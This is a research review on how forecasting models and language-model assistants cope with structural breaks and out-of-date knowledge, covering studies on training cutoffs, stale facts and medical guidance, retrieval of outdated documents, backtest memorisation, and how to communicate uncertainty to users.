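
Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences of 30 input-outcome pairs. A break partway through each sequence replaced one linear relationship between inputs and outcomes with another. The break came at a random point between the 10th and 20th pair in training, but always at the 12th in the 5,000 test sequences. The transformers' parameters stayed fixed during the test, so the models could adjust only by using the earlier part of the sequence,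 much as a chat assistant uses the earlier part of a conversation.

When the date of the break is unknown, the best method is Bayesian averaging, which weights the forecasts for all possible break dates by their probabilities. The transformers that didn't receive the date nearly matched it, but even Bayesian averaging fails at first, because the data contain no sign of a break until it has happened.

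| Information about the break | Error before the break | First forecast after the break | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact date in advance | Lowest | About as good as a forecast made without data | Improves as new data arrive |
| Exact date just after the break | Higher | Error almost ten times as large | Catches up after one step |
| Only a range of dates, or nothing | Higher | Error almost ten times as large | Needs several more observations |

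Transformers that were given the date of the break made more accurate forecasts even before it happened, because the others had to allow for a break at any moment. The old data was sometimes still useful after a known break. When the new relationship was roughly the reverse of the old one, a transformer that had the date used the old data with the relationship reversed, and matched the best available method.

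Even the transformers that received no information about the break had some from training, where every sequence broke between the 10th and 20th pair. Their success therefore shows that a network can learn to handle breaks like those in its training data. Dudley and colleagues also proved that a transformer can approximate Bayesian averaging as closely as desired when there is one break between two linear relationships. They didn't prove that training will produce such a transformer.

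They then gave the dates of real events to an existing forecasting model. One test used infectious disease data from Thailand between 1980 and 2021, around changes in government policy. When the model had to forecast across a policy change from shortly before it, adding the distance to the change reduced the error by about 25%. The advantage faded as new data arrived. Every version of the model also received the expected direction of the change, up or down, which a forecaster may not know when a policy is new.

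In the other test, which Dudley and colleagues describe as volatility forecasting, the model predicted the next day's federal funds rate and S&P 500 index. Its error was lowest for both when its inputs included the number of business days to or from the nearest Federal Reserve announcement. This is a milder test, because the Federal Reserve makes about eight scheduled announcements a year and the model's three years of training data contained many of them. A lender could likewise add the starting date of a debt-relief scheme to its adviser's inputs, but the adviser would still need data on earlier schemes to learn what usually happens after one starts.

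### Forecasts of real events with and without news

News can inform a language model about recent changes, but it can also lead the model to answer as if something has changed when nothing has. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four models from 2025 on 150 prediction-market questions about events after the models' training cutoffs. Each model answered once without news and once with up to ten news excerpts published before the question was created. The table shows the average accuracy of the four models.

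| Topic | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Averaged across all topics, accuracy was almost the same without news (64%) as with it (62%). The differences within topics are uncertain because each topic had only 25 questions, and one misleading story could affect all four models.

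One of three typical errors Karkar and Chopra describe is recency bias, where a model gives too much weight to the latest news. Asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June, a model without news correctly answered no, reasoning that the index was struggling to pass 6,000. After reading about record highs and analysts' higher targets, it answered yes.

Another error is giving too much weight to rumours. One model correctly predicted, with 85% confidence, that American tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, but changed its answer after reading headlines that such an increase was likely. Headlines about a possible tariff are weak evidence that a government will introduce one by a given date.

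The third error is definition drift, where the news changes what the model takes the question to mean. When asked without news whether applications for MATS would open in March, a model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications that month. When given news excerpts that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, the model answered as if the question were about a trade fair.

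In the first two cases, the models abandoned a pattern that still held, like a lender who assumes a recession after one bad month. In the third, the model used the base rate for the wrong group. An adviser that searches the news might avoid this by first writing down what the question means.

Newer models may make these errors less often. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, provide less direct evidence on whether models forecast worse as their knowledge ages. They tested five leading models on questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's training cutoff. Relative to human crowd forecasts, four of the five did worse on the later questions than on the earlier ones, as one would expect if their knowledge was going out of date. The largest gap was 0.061 in the Brier score, which is the average squared error of a probability forecast. Always forecasting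 50% would score 0.25. But the gaps shrank sharply when Zhang and Stadie tested all five models over the same period, so the choice of questions may explain much of the pattern.

### Finding policy turning points in central bank texts

A language model can be useful without forecasting. *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data* (Yi, Mehra and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to propose dates when American monetary policy changed course. The model compared the minutes of consecutive Federal Reserve meetings from 2010 to 2024 and judged whether each pair marked a major turn. A Chow-style test then checked each proposed date against 14 financial and economic series, using the 90 days before and after it.

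The full method also works from the data back to the minutes. A statistical detector proposes dates, and the language model accepts those that the minutes could plausibly explain. Yi and colleagues compared the results with a list of 26 policy changes. The F1 score combines the share of those changes that were found with the share of proposed dates that were right.

| Method | Events found, out of 26 | Proposed dates that were right | F1 score |
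|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, checked by the test | 20 | 87% | 0.82 |
| Best detector using only data | 17 | 71% | 0.68 |
| PCMCI, another data detector | 9 | 69% | 0.46 |
| Language model combined with PCMCI | 23 | 77% | 0.82 |

The Chow-style test confirmed every date the language model proposed, so it had no effect on these results. It compared models with 315 parameters using only about 63 trading days on each side of a date. To find out whether such a test can reject a bad proposal, researchers would need to run it on dates when policy didn't change.

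The scoring was also generous. A date counted as right if it fell within 90 days of a listed event, and more than 60% of all days in the period did. The data detectors got 64–71% of their dates right, which is little better than random dates might have done. The language model's result is more impressive, since 18 of its 20 matches were on the exact day.

That precision would not be available in real time, because the matches use meeting dates and the Federal Reserve publishes its minutes about three weeks later. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026), a separate study of the same documents, allows for this delay.

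The language model may also have memorised some of the turning points. Its training data probably contained years of commentary on these events, so it could recognise a famous meeting instead of inferring a change from the text. Another language model, GPT-5.5, drafted the list of events, although the researchers checked each one against official records. Repeating the work with DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a similar F1 score of 0.83 for the text-based method, but that model could have learned from the same commentary.

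For a lender, the approach has a statistical advantage regardless of these results. If the lender uses a language model to identify, from the text of a new law, the date when defaults might change, it can test that date alone, which requires weaker evidence than searching for the date. But the test is valid only if the model's choice of date wasn't informed by what happened to defaults. The approach also can't find a break that nobody has written about. In Yi and colleagues' study, only PCMCI found the change around the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023.

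### Testing a model on a past it may remember

Economists normally backtest a forecasting method by fitting it to the data available at each past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Retraining a large language model for every date is expensive, so researchers often prompt it to forecast as if the year were, say, 2019, but its training data may already include what happened afterwards.

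Arunkumar and colleagues measured this memory by giving models only a date and asking whether American economic growth in that quarter was above 2%. They compared ordinary models with memory-free versions, trained only on text from before the outcome. Even the memory-free versions ranked a strong quarter above a weak one up to 64% of the time, because they had picked up general patterns about dates and eras. A score above 50%, the level expected by chance, is therefore not enough to show memory. Six of the seven ordinary models, all from 2024, did significantly better than the memory-free model on the same questions.

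It is harder to tell whether such memory improves forecasts. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) distinguishes between memorising an outcome and using that memory in a forecast, since only using it inflates a backtest. Arunkumar and colleagues estimated that memory changed the error of their GDP forecasts by a few percent, but their test could reliably detect only changes of about 9–13% or more. As with the early tests of the Lucas critique, the failure to find an effect is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

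Zhang and Stadie show that even a faint memory can greatly improve a score. They assume that memory pulls a forecast towards the true outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is how much of the answer the model has memorized, from 0 to 1. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give an event a 60% chance, and the event happened. If w is 0.5, the forecast rises to 80% and the squared error falls by three-quarters, from 0.16 to 0.04.

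Having seen an outcome in training helps a model most when the outcome was surprising and the training data covered it well. Financial crises and pandemics meet both conditions, so a backtest is likely to overstate a model's performance most in the periods that should show how it handles a structural break.

The usual check for memory compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that these scores alone can't separate memory from legitimate knowledge, since a model also knows more about the circumstances of events near its cutoff. To separate them, researchers need either an outside reference, such as a similar model with an earlier cutoff, or a test for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. When Zhang and Stadie applied these methods to leading models, they found one clear sign of memory.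 Five other models looked suspicious on the usual check but showed no significant evidence of memory under these methods.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows is not a reliable solution. Arunkumar and colleagues cite research in which models recalled past economic figures even when told to respect an earlier cutoff. Several groups instead prevent the model from learning the answers:

- **Models with fixed cutoffs.** *DatedGPT (2026)* trains a separate model for each year and uses it to predict share returns from the next year's headlines. A version trained beyond the test period raised the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, from 3.20 to 3.65. But another family of date-limited models showed no such gain.
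- **Artificial training data.** *MACROCAST (2026)* adjusts a forecasting model at each date, using artificial data from economic models fitted only to the figures available then.
- **Live tests.** *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy? (2026)* collects forecasts before the official figures appear and compares them with those of professional forecasters and the Federal Reserve.

Live tests are the cleanest, but they take time. *Fake Date Tests (2026)* points out that few economic data have appeared since current models were released. A model released a year ago has at most about four new quarterly GDP figures to predict, and those quarters may not include a break.

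*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters (2025)* explains that a model trained to forecast using past events carries what it learned from one event into its forecast of the next. Training on the events in date order keeps the model from seeing later outcomes before it forecasts earlier events, but the model then learns to forecast only a short way ahead.

### When test scores go out of date

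A benchmark score is also a base rate, since it measures how often a model succeeds on a defined group of tasks. It can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because the tasks people bring to the model change. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated tasks, including medical questions, patents and legal citations. They checked how well past scores predicted each model's score in the next period.

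Using only the latest year's score reduced the average prediction error by about a third compared with averaging all earlier years. With monthly scores, the reduction was about a fifth. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled when the latest available score was 12 months old instead of one month old.

Scores don't always fall over time. Two versions of GPT-5.6, a model from July 2026, did worse on more recent scientific citations but better on questions about more recent news articles. In both cases, the most recent score was the best single predictor of the next one.

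Recent scores also help with choosing a model. When Thomas and colleagues took time into account, they were about half as likely to choose a model that did more than two percentage points worse than the best one in the following year. But over single months, using the latest score improved the predictions without improving the choice of model, because much of the change affected all the models alike. Similarly, in the LendingClub loans, risk levels changed more than the ranking of borrowers.

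After an abrupt break, even a recent ranking can be almost useless. Xue (2026), in *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting*, explains why with an outcome that depends on two factors. If a model gets their effects wrong by a and b, its extra squared error is

a² + b² + 2 × correlation × a × b

Suppose the model overstates the effect of one factor by 0.5 and understates the effect of the other by 0.5. If the factors have a correlation of 0.95, the mistakes almost cancel and the extra error is 0.025. If the correlation changes to −0.75, the extra error is 0.875, or 35 times as large, even though each factor affects the outcome as before.

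Xue tested 96 versions of four types of forecasting model on artificial data with a shift of this kind. Their error rankings before and after the shift were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.08. The models with the lowest error before the shift, 0.0375, had an error of 0.63 after it, while others went from 0.0446 to only 0.26. Trying more models didn't solve the problem, since a wider search also makes it easier to find a model that fits the past by chance.

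Wind and solar power grew quickly in Germany between 2012 and 2017, and the correlation between the electricity price at a given hour and the price 24 hours earlier fell from 0.70 to 0.51. But prices continued to respond to the demand that wind and solar power couldn't meet, and the correlation between daily changes in price and daily changes in that demand stayed between 0.76 and 0.81.

A model that Xue built around this more stable relationship had an error of 0.18 in the period with more wind and solar power, compared with 0.38–0.40 for the models chosen for their past performance. It also stopped using its finer learned adjustments when inputs fell outside the training range. Without this safeguard, its error was 0.42, so the stable relationship alone was not enough. Xue could draw on knowledge of how electricity markets set prices, but a lender may have no equally dependable relationship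 between borrowers' circumstances and default.

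## How a language model can tell that its knowledge is out of date

A lender eventually discovers that its estimated default rate is out of date because it sees whether its loans are repaid, but a chat assistant seldom learns how its advice turned out. If it tells someone that lending money to a friend's restaurant is fairly safe, it is unlikely to find out that the restaurant closed two years later. Users can rate an answer, but a rating mostly shows whether they liked it. Statistical alarms need data on outcomes, so an assistant has to look for other signs that its knowledge is out of date, in the model itself, in the question or in newer documents.

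### Blurred training cutoffs

A model can first compare today's date with its training cutoff, but the cutoff is often unclear. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked 35 models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. They chose events that were hard to predict, such as an actor's death on a particular date. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2. The researchers then used a change-point detector, which works much like the tests for several breaks in economic data, to look for dates when the average score changed.

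| Model | Cutoff according to the developer | Cutoff according to the model | When the score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
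| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Asking a model for its own cutoff is unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B gave a date two years earlier than the point where its answers got worse. The developer's date can mislead too, since the same model's score fell ten months before the cutoff OpenAI published.

Many models also seem to have an earlier, partial cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such drops may come from separate phases of training. But 12 models from nine companies have their first drop in February 2023, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the drops came only from each company's training phases. The questions may have become harder then, or the web text that all these companies use may have changed. The last drop is probably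 the better guide to when a model's knowledge ends.

Models also differ in how they behave beyond that point. The prompt told them to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. After its last drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions, while GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% and got most of the rest wrong.

A user may not know that the date matters. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention, it relied on outdated American limits and expressed no doubt. It didn't mention that the European Union had adopted a stricter limit of 15 micrograms in February 2024.

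### Telling the model what day it is

Developers can put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested a small model they had trained to use such a date, using prompts that gave 351 different years as the current one. When asked for the year, the model answered correctly 94.6% of the time. When it continued phrases such as "In 2019 there", where "was" treats 2019 as past and "will" treats it as future, the year implied by its verbs matched the prompt only 1.7% of the time.

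The best of the larger models tested, Qwen 3.5 27B, always stated the right year, but its verb tenses matched that year in 53% of cases. This shows that a model can repeat the correct date without adjusting everything that depends on it. Verb tense is a narrow test, though, and the result doesn't show that the model's advice is out of date.

Putting a date in the question may help when a model has learned both an old fact and its replacement. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four small models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new chief executive. Where a model could produce the new name, it still preferred the old one in 4–10% of cases. Adding a date to the question reversed the preference in 61–81% of those cases, while telling the model to give the most up-to-date fact did so in only 15–42%.

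The higher figure is partly a result of how the researchers selected their cases, which were ones where a dated question already brought out the new name. They also measured only which of two names the model rated as more likely. When the models wrote freely, no method reliably produced the new name. Adding a date takes little effort and is worth trying, but it can't supply a fact missing from the training data.

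### Stale answers can look confident

An assistant could instead warn users whenever it is unsure. This works only if it is less certain of its stale answers than of its correct ones. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models, using 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts about who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. Wikidata, a public database, supplied the dates when each person or owner took over, which showed whether the right answer had changed since each model's training cutoff.

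They then trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates some property from a model's activations, the numbers the model calculates while producing an answer. This one used a weighted sum of those numbers to estimate whether the fact had changed. They trained it on some facts and tested it on others.

The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The LendingClub credit models scored about 0.65 on the same measure.

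| Method | What it uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on changed facts | Activations | 0.89 |
| Token entropy | How widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | Whether repeated answers differ in meaning | 0.54 |
| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | Activations | 0.57 |
| Probe trained to detect false statements | Activations | 0.53 |

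The probe for changed facts scored between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on the model, while the methods based on uncertainty or correctness scored close to chance. The training labels seem to matter more than the type of probe, since the false-statement detector reached 0.82 when retrained on changed facts.

A stale answer can look confident because the model did learn it. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach. A model can give the same outdated answer repeatedly, so checking whether its answers agree doesn't help. Entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, averaged 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for names of former office-holders and 2.93 for invented names. The values overlapped so much that a typical entropy threshold missed 55% of the former office-holders. In 31% of those cases, the model was more confident than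 in its median correct answer.

An assistant that warns only when its uncertainty is high would therefore catch many invented names but miss more than half of these stale ones. The lack of a warning would also falsely reassure users.

### What the probe may be detecting

A fact can have changed only if the question is about a time after the cutoff, so a probe could score well just by detecting the year in the question. Elbadry and colleagues therefore tested it only on questions about years after the cutoff, which lowered the AUROC by 0.07 on average. Even among those years, a fact is more likely to have changed by the later ones, so the year may still explain part of the result.

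Another test used identical questions on pairs of models with cutoffs on either side of a change. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. This rules out explanations that depend on the question alone, such as how famous the person is. But a probe that had roughly learned its own model's cutoff might also do well on this test.

No model contains a record of events after its training data ended, so the probe must rely on indirect clues. One might be how often an office gets a new holder. The researchers' experiments suggest that the probe detects competition between several possible names. If so, it estimates how likely a change is, and that estimate is a base rate that could become outdated if, for example, football clubs began to keep their coaches for longer.

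The models hardly use this signal. When the researchers removed it from Llama 2's activations, none of 300 answers changed. A developer would have to run the probe alongside the model and turn the probe's score into a warning. Outsiders can do this only for models with published weights.

The models were also small and old, with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. Even the best-informed one correctly answered only 763 of about 3,200 questions about facts that hadn't changed. If a model is unsure about most unchanged facts too, its uncertainty is unlikely to distinguish them from changed ones, so uncertainty might be a somewhat better signal in a model that knows more.

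Probes don't detect every kind of staleness either. Hossain and colleagues trained one to detect when a model had learned both the old and the new fact but preferred the old one. Its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66.

### Outdated medical guidance

Medical guidelines are closer to advice than facts such as the names of football coaches are. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, a test based on 721 differences between older and newer versions of guidelines. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

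They tested 14 models, of which the following are a selection.

| Model | Current guidance | Outdated guidance | Other wrong answer | "I don't know" or no valid choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 15% | 3% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 17% | 3% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 8% | 2% | 46% |
| MedGemma 27B | 54% | 16% | 6% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 25% | 14% | 6% |

When GPT-5 chose a wrong treatment or threshold, it chose the one from the old guideline 84% of the time. The other two wrong options were in neither the old guideline nor the new one.

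GPT-4o chose outdated guidance half as often as GPT-5, but mainly because it answered far fewer questions. When it did answer, it chose outdated guidance 14% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5. Saying "I don't know" more often therefore did little to filter out old guidance in particular, as the results on confidence would suggest.

Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that the training data contain more text about older guidelines because doctors and researchers have had longer to cite them. If that is right, an assistant should allow for changes it may have missed in the few years before its cutoff, as well as those after it.

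Models were also poor at dating a change from memory. The researchers asked them whether the old and new recommendations were valid in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at about the right point in only 4% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no consistent pattern.

The test included no commercial model newer than GPT-5, but a similar test covered some newer ones. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules were reversed, 87 of them in medicine. On recent medical reversals, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 87% of the time and GPT-4o 76%, while all the models were almost always right about reversals from long before their training. GPT-5.5 answered between 92% and 100% of its questions correctly, depending on the field. Newer models may therefore be more accurate about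 current guidance, though the two tests use different questions and neither includes models from the second half of 2026.

### Why search doesn't settle the matter

Searching for newer information doesn't always help a model whose memory is out of date. On TempoMed-Bench, one search system raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance from 80% to 85%, but another lowered it to 77%. Neither system changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by much more than one percentage point. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the model had found the right guideline, but a web search had also returned documents that conflicted with it.

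A search can lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Ahmed and colleagues took questions that models had answered correctly and added one genuine but outdated document to each. With no instruction to trust the document, Llama 3.1 8B switched to a wrong answer in 30% of cases and Qwen 2.5 7B in 37%. When the prompt told them to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

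GPT-5.5 had better knowledge, but in a stress test a single outdated document still overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The test doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, where a search usually returns several documents. But it does mean that a model's high score without search is a poor guide to how well it will do with search.

Four open models tested in every field followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, so their problem was deciding which documents to trust. In 50 cases, the researchers changed only the date of the question, so that the same old document was still valid in one version and outdated in the other. The models mostly failed to adjust to the change in date. When the researchers stated in the prompt when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 47, or in all 50 if the information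 was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

Someone still has to find that end date, and ordinary search doesn't check for it. Many systems rank documents by how similar they are to the question. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the deadline, so the ranking doesn't show which one applies.

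In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, ranking documents by date as well as similarity reduced the harm from outdated ones by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit nearly disappeared when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

Storing the period during which each fact holds is more promising. On one test in *NuggetIndex* (2026), a system that did this gave conflicting facts in only 1% of its answers. Keeping only the latest version of everything almost eliminated conflicts, but it found none of the facts that another test asked about.

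### From facts to base rates

All these studies concern statements that were right until some date and then became wrong. A base rate, such as the failure rate of new restaurants, can instead drift a little every month, and often nobody announces the change, so an assistant may find no notice of it. Medical guidelines are the most similar to base rates, because a recommendation usually rests on a relationship between a treatment and its results. But in those cases experts had already noticed the change and published it.

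Questions about rates can also seem to have permanent answers. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) found that whether an answer changes over time was the best predictor of whether GPT-4o would search for it. The paper's classifier for detecting whether answers change sometimes treated words like "most" and "healthiest" as descriptions of something permanent. An assistant with the same weakness might not search when someone asks which businesses fail most often.

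Direct evidence on outdated rates is hard to find. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) describes a suitable method. It has language models generate the percentages in a yearly survey of cybersecurity staff and compares them with the real results from 2017 to 2025. The comparison shows whether a model's percentages change with the real ones or stay much the same from year to year.

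Researchers could do the same with default rates, accident rates or rents. They would ask a model for the current figure, with and without a date and with and without search, then compare each answer with the last figure before the training cutoff. To test relationships, they would ask about separate groups, such as borrowers with and without secure jobs. Until someone does this, the results for facts give reason to doubt a model's base rates, but they can't show how wrong those rates are.

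The probe might not work for rates either. An office has one holder at a time, so it is clear when the answer has changed, but researchers would first have to decide how large a change in a rate counts as a new answer. Elbadry and colleagues say that gradual changes would need new evaluation methods.

### A check without outcome data

An assistant can still look for signs of a break before it relies on an old rate. Suppose someone asks in the summer of 2025 how likely an American with student loans is to be seriously behind on them. The assistant's training data end in late 2024, and it recalls a figure of less than 1%.

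| Step | In the student-loan example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the outcome, group and period | Share of borrowers at least 90 days overdue, summer 2025 | Untested as a safeguard |
| Date the evidence | The 1% figure is from the end of 2024 | Partly tested, on facts: dated questions helped small models in Hossain and colleagues, but models misstated their own cutoffs in Pęzik and colleagues |
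| Search for newer figures | Almost 8% in the first quarter of 2025, about 10% in the second | Tested on medical guidance, with mixed results, by Guan and colleagues |
| Ask whether a rule, definition or incentive has changed | Missed payments didn't appear as delinquencies on credit records until early 2025 | Partly tested: large models used an end date well when Ahmed and colleagues supplied it |
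| Compare the old figure with the new one | The old figure reflects the reporting rules, so the assistant should drop it | Untested for assistants |

No study has tested the whole procedure, and none of the evidence in the table concerns base rates.

Writing down the question first shows that the user asked about the share of borrowers who are behind, while the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's figures give the share of student debt that is overdue. These shares can differ if people with large debts fall behind more or less often than others.

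The assistant should date a figure by the period it describes. An article from June 2025 may quote a default rate from 2023, and a search that sorts by publication date would make that rate look new. If a figure comes from the assistant's memory and has no date, the assistant should assume it is at least as old as the training cutoff, and quite possibly older.

A language model should search even when it is confident, because the evidence on facts suggests that confidence is a poor sign of whether something has changed. It should also search separately for changes in the rules. A search for the latest delinquency rate would find the jump to 8%, but the model would also need to search for changes in how lenders report student loans to explain most of that jump. Language models may be fairly good at finding rule changes. One was fairly good at finding policy changes in central bank minutes,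 though memory may have helped it.

The answers determine how to combine the figures. If the definition is the same and the new figure rests on only a few cases, a weighted average like the lender's makes sense. If the definition has changed, as in the student-loan example, an average of 1% and 10% would be meaningless. If a new rule has only just taken effect, there may be no relevant figures, and the assistant then has to reason about how people will respond or look for places that already have a similar rule.

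When the search finds nothing newer, the assistant can work out how far the rate would have to move to change its advice. A lender that breaks even at 7% has little room for error if its only figure is an old 5%, and much more if that old figure is 1%.

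## Telling users that advice may rest on outdated data

An adviser whose base rate may be out of date has to decide what to tell the user. Presenting only the figures leaves the user to judge whether something has changed, and people make predictable mistakes when they judge this alone.

### How people judge change without help

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested people's judgement with two urns, one containing mostly red balls and the other mostly blue. Each round started with the red urn, but before every draw, including the first, a computer might switch permanently to the blue one. Participants knew the chance of a switch (2% to 20% per draw) and the mix of colours in the urns (60:40 to 90:10). They had to judge from the balls drawn whether the switch had happened.

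How strongly a blue ball suggests a switch depends on how common switches are and how much the urns differ. Suppose the first ball is blue. If switches are rare (2%) and the urns are similar (60:40), the chance that the computer has switched is only 3%. If switches are common (20%) and the urns are very different (90:10), the chance is 69%.

Participants adjusted to these differences much too little. In each of 18 rounds in the first experiment, 40 people estimated the chance of a switch after each of ten balls. In the setting with common switches and clear signals, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimate by 23 percentage points but raised it by only 12. They underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings, and most strongly in this one.

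In the third experiment, fifty people predicted the colour of the next ball, so they should have begun to predict blue once the chance of a switch passed 50%. They waited on average until the chance was 90% when switches were common and signals clear, but changed their prediction at a chance of only 11% when switches were rare and signals unclear.

Massey and Wu argue that this happens because people focus on the latest signal and neglect the process that produced it. The neglect weakened after the first few rounds but never disappeared. The same pattern appeared in an intermediate experiment designed to rule out simple imprecision as the cause.

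A lender with the same tendencies would stop lending too soon after one bad month in a calm period, and keep lending for too long after several recent breaks and a sharp jump in defaults. Telling the lender how often breaks happen is unlikely to be enough, because the participants had the equivalent figures on the screen throughout. The adviser should combine the evidence for the lender and give the resulting chance of a break. Real lenders face a harder task than the participants did, since nobody can tell them the true frequency of breaks.

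### Ranges, caveats and trust

Advisers might hesitate to mention doubts for fear of losing users' trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. All participants then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

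| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no significant effect on trust in this experiment, but it slightly reduced trust in the number when the researchers pooled the first four experiments. The verbal caveat reduced trust in the number considerably more. In the later experiments, neither form significantly reduced trust in the people who produced the figures. The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw different versions of a real article. Adding a range to the unemployment rate made readers see it as less certain, but didn't significantly reduce their trust in it.

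People noticed that a range was there, but halving or doubling its width made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. The word "estimated" had no effect on perceived uncertainty, so an adviser that relies on it gives users no warning.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people judged how likely answers from three now-old models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, were to be right. Participants rated a right answer higher than a wrong one only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors.

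Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording, so that some answers began with "I am not sure" and others with "I am sure". When they looked only at answers whose wording matched the model's internal probability, participants' judgements were noticeably better, but their decisions were not. On multiple-choice questions, participants usually chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. A warning should therefore tell the user what to check, because knowing that an answer may be wrong is of little use to someone who can't find a better one.

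Both sets of experiments concern uncertainty in general, and they didn't test the problems that outdated data creates. The lender's 2,000 old loans give a 95% range of about 4% to 6% around the default rate of 5%. This range allows for chance in the old sample but not for a break since then. If the true rate has moved to 10%, the range is badly wrong, and it may look reassuring because it is narrow.

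Wording based on a language model's confidence could mislead in a similar way. Elbadry and colleagues found that models often had high confidence about facts that had changed, so an outdated answer could come with the words "I am sure." Verbal caveats reduce users' trust, but that might even be appropriate here, since users should trust a number less if it is probably out of date.

### What the Bank of England learned

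The Bank of England has more experience than most advisers in explaining uncertain forecasts to the public. In the 1990s it began publishing fan charts, which surround the most likely path of a variable such as inflation with bands that widen further into the future. The bands show how likely the variable is to end up within a given range.

After large errors in its inflation forecasts, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, recommended dropping the fan charts. The Bank based their width on its forecast errors since 2004, with less weight on 2020. Bernanke considered this a defensible start but pointed out that it does not account for changes in the structure of the economy. The width of a fan chart can therefore be outdated,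 just as the forecast can.

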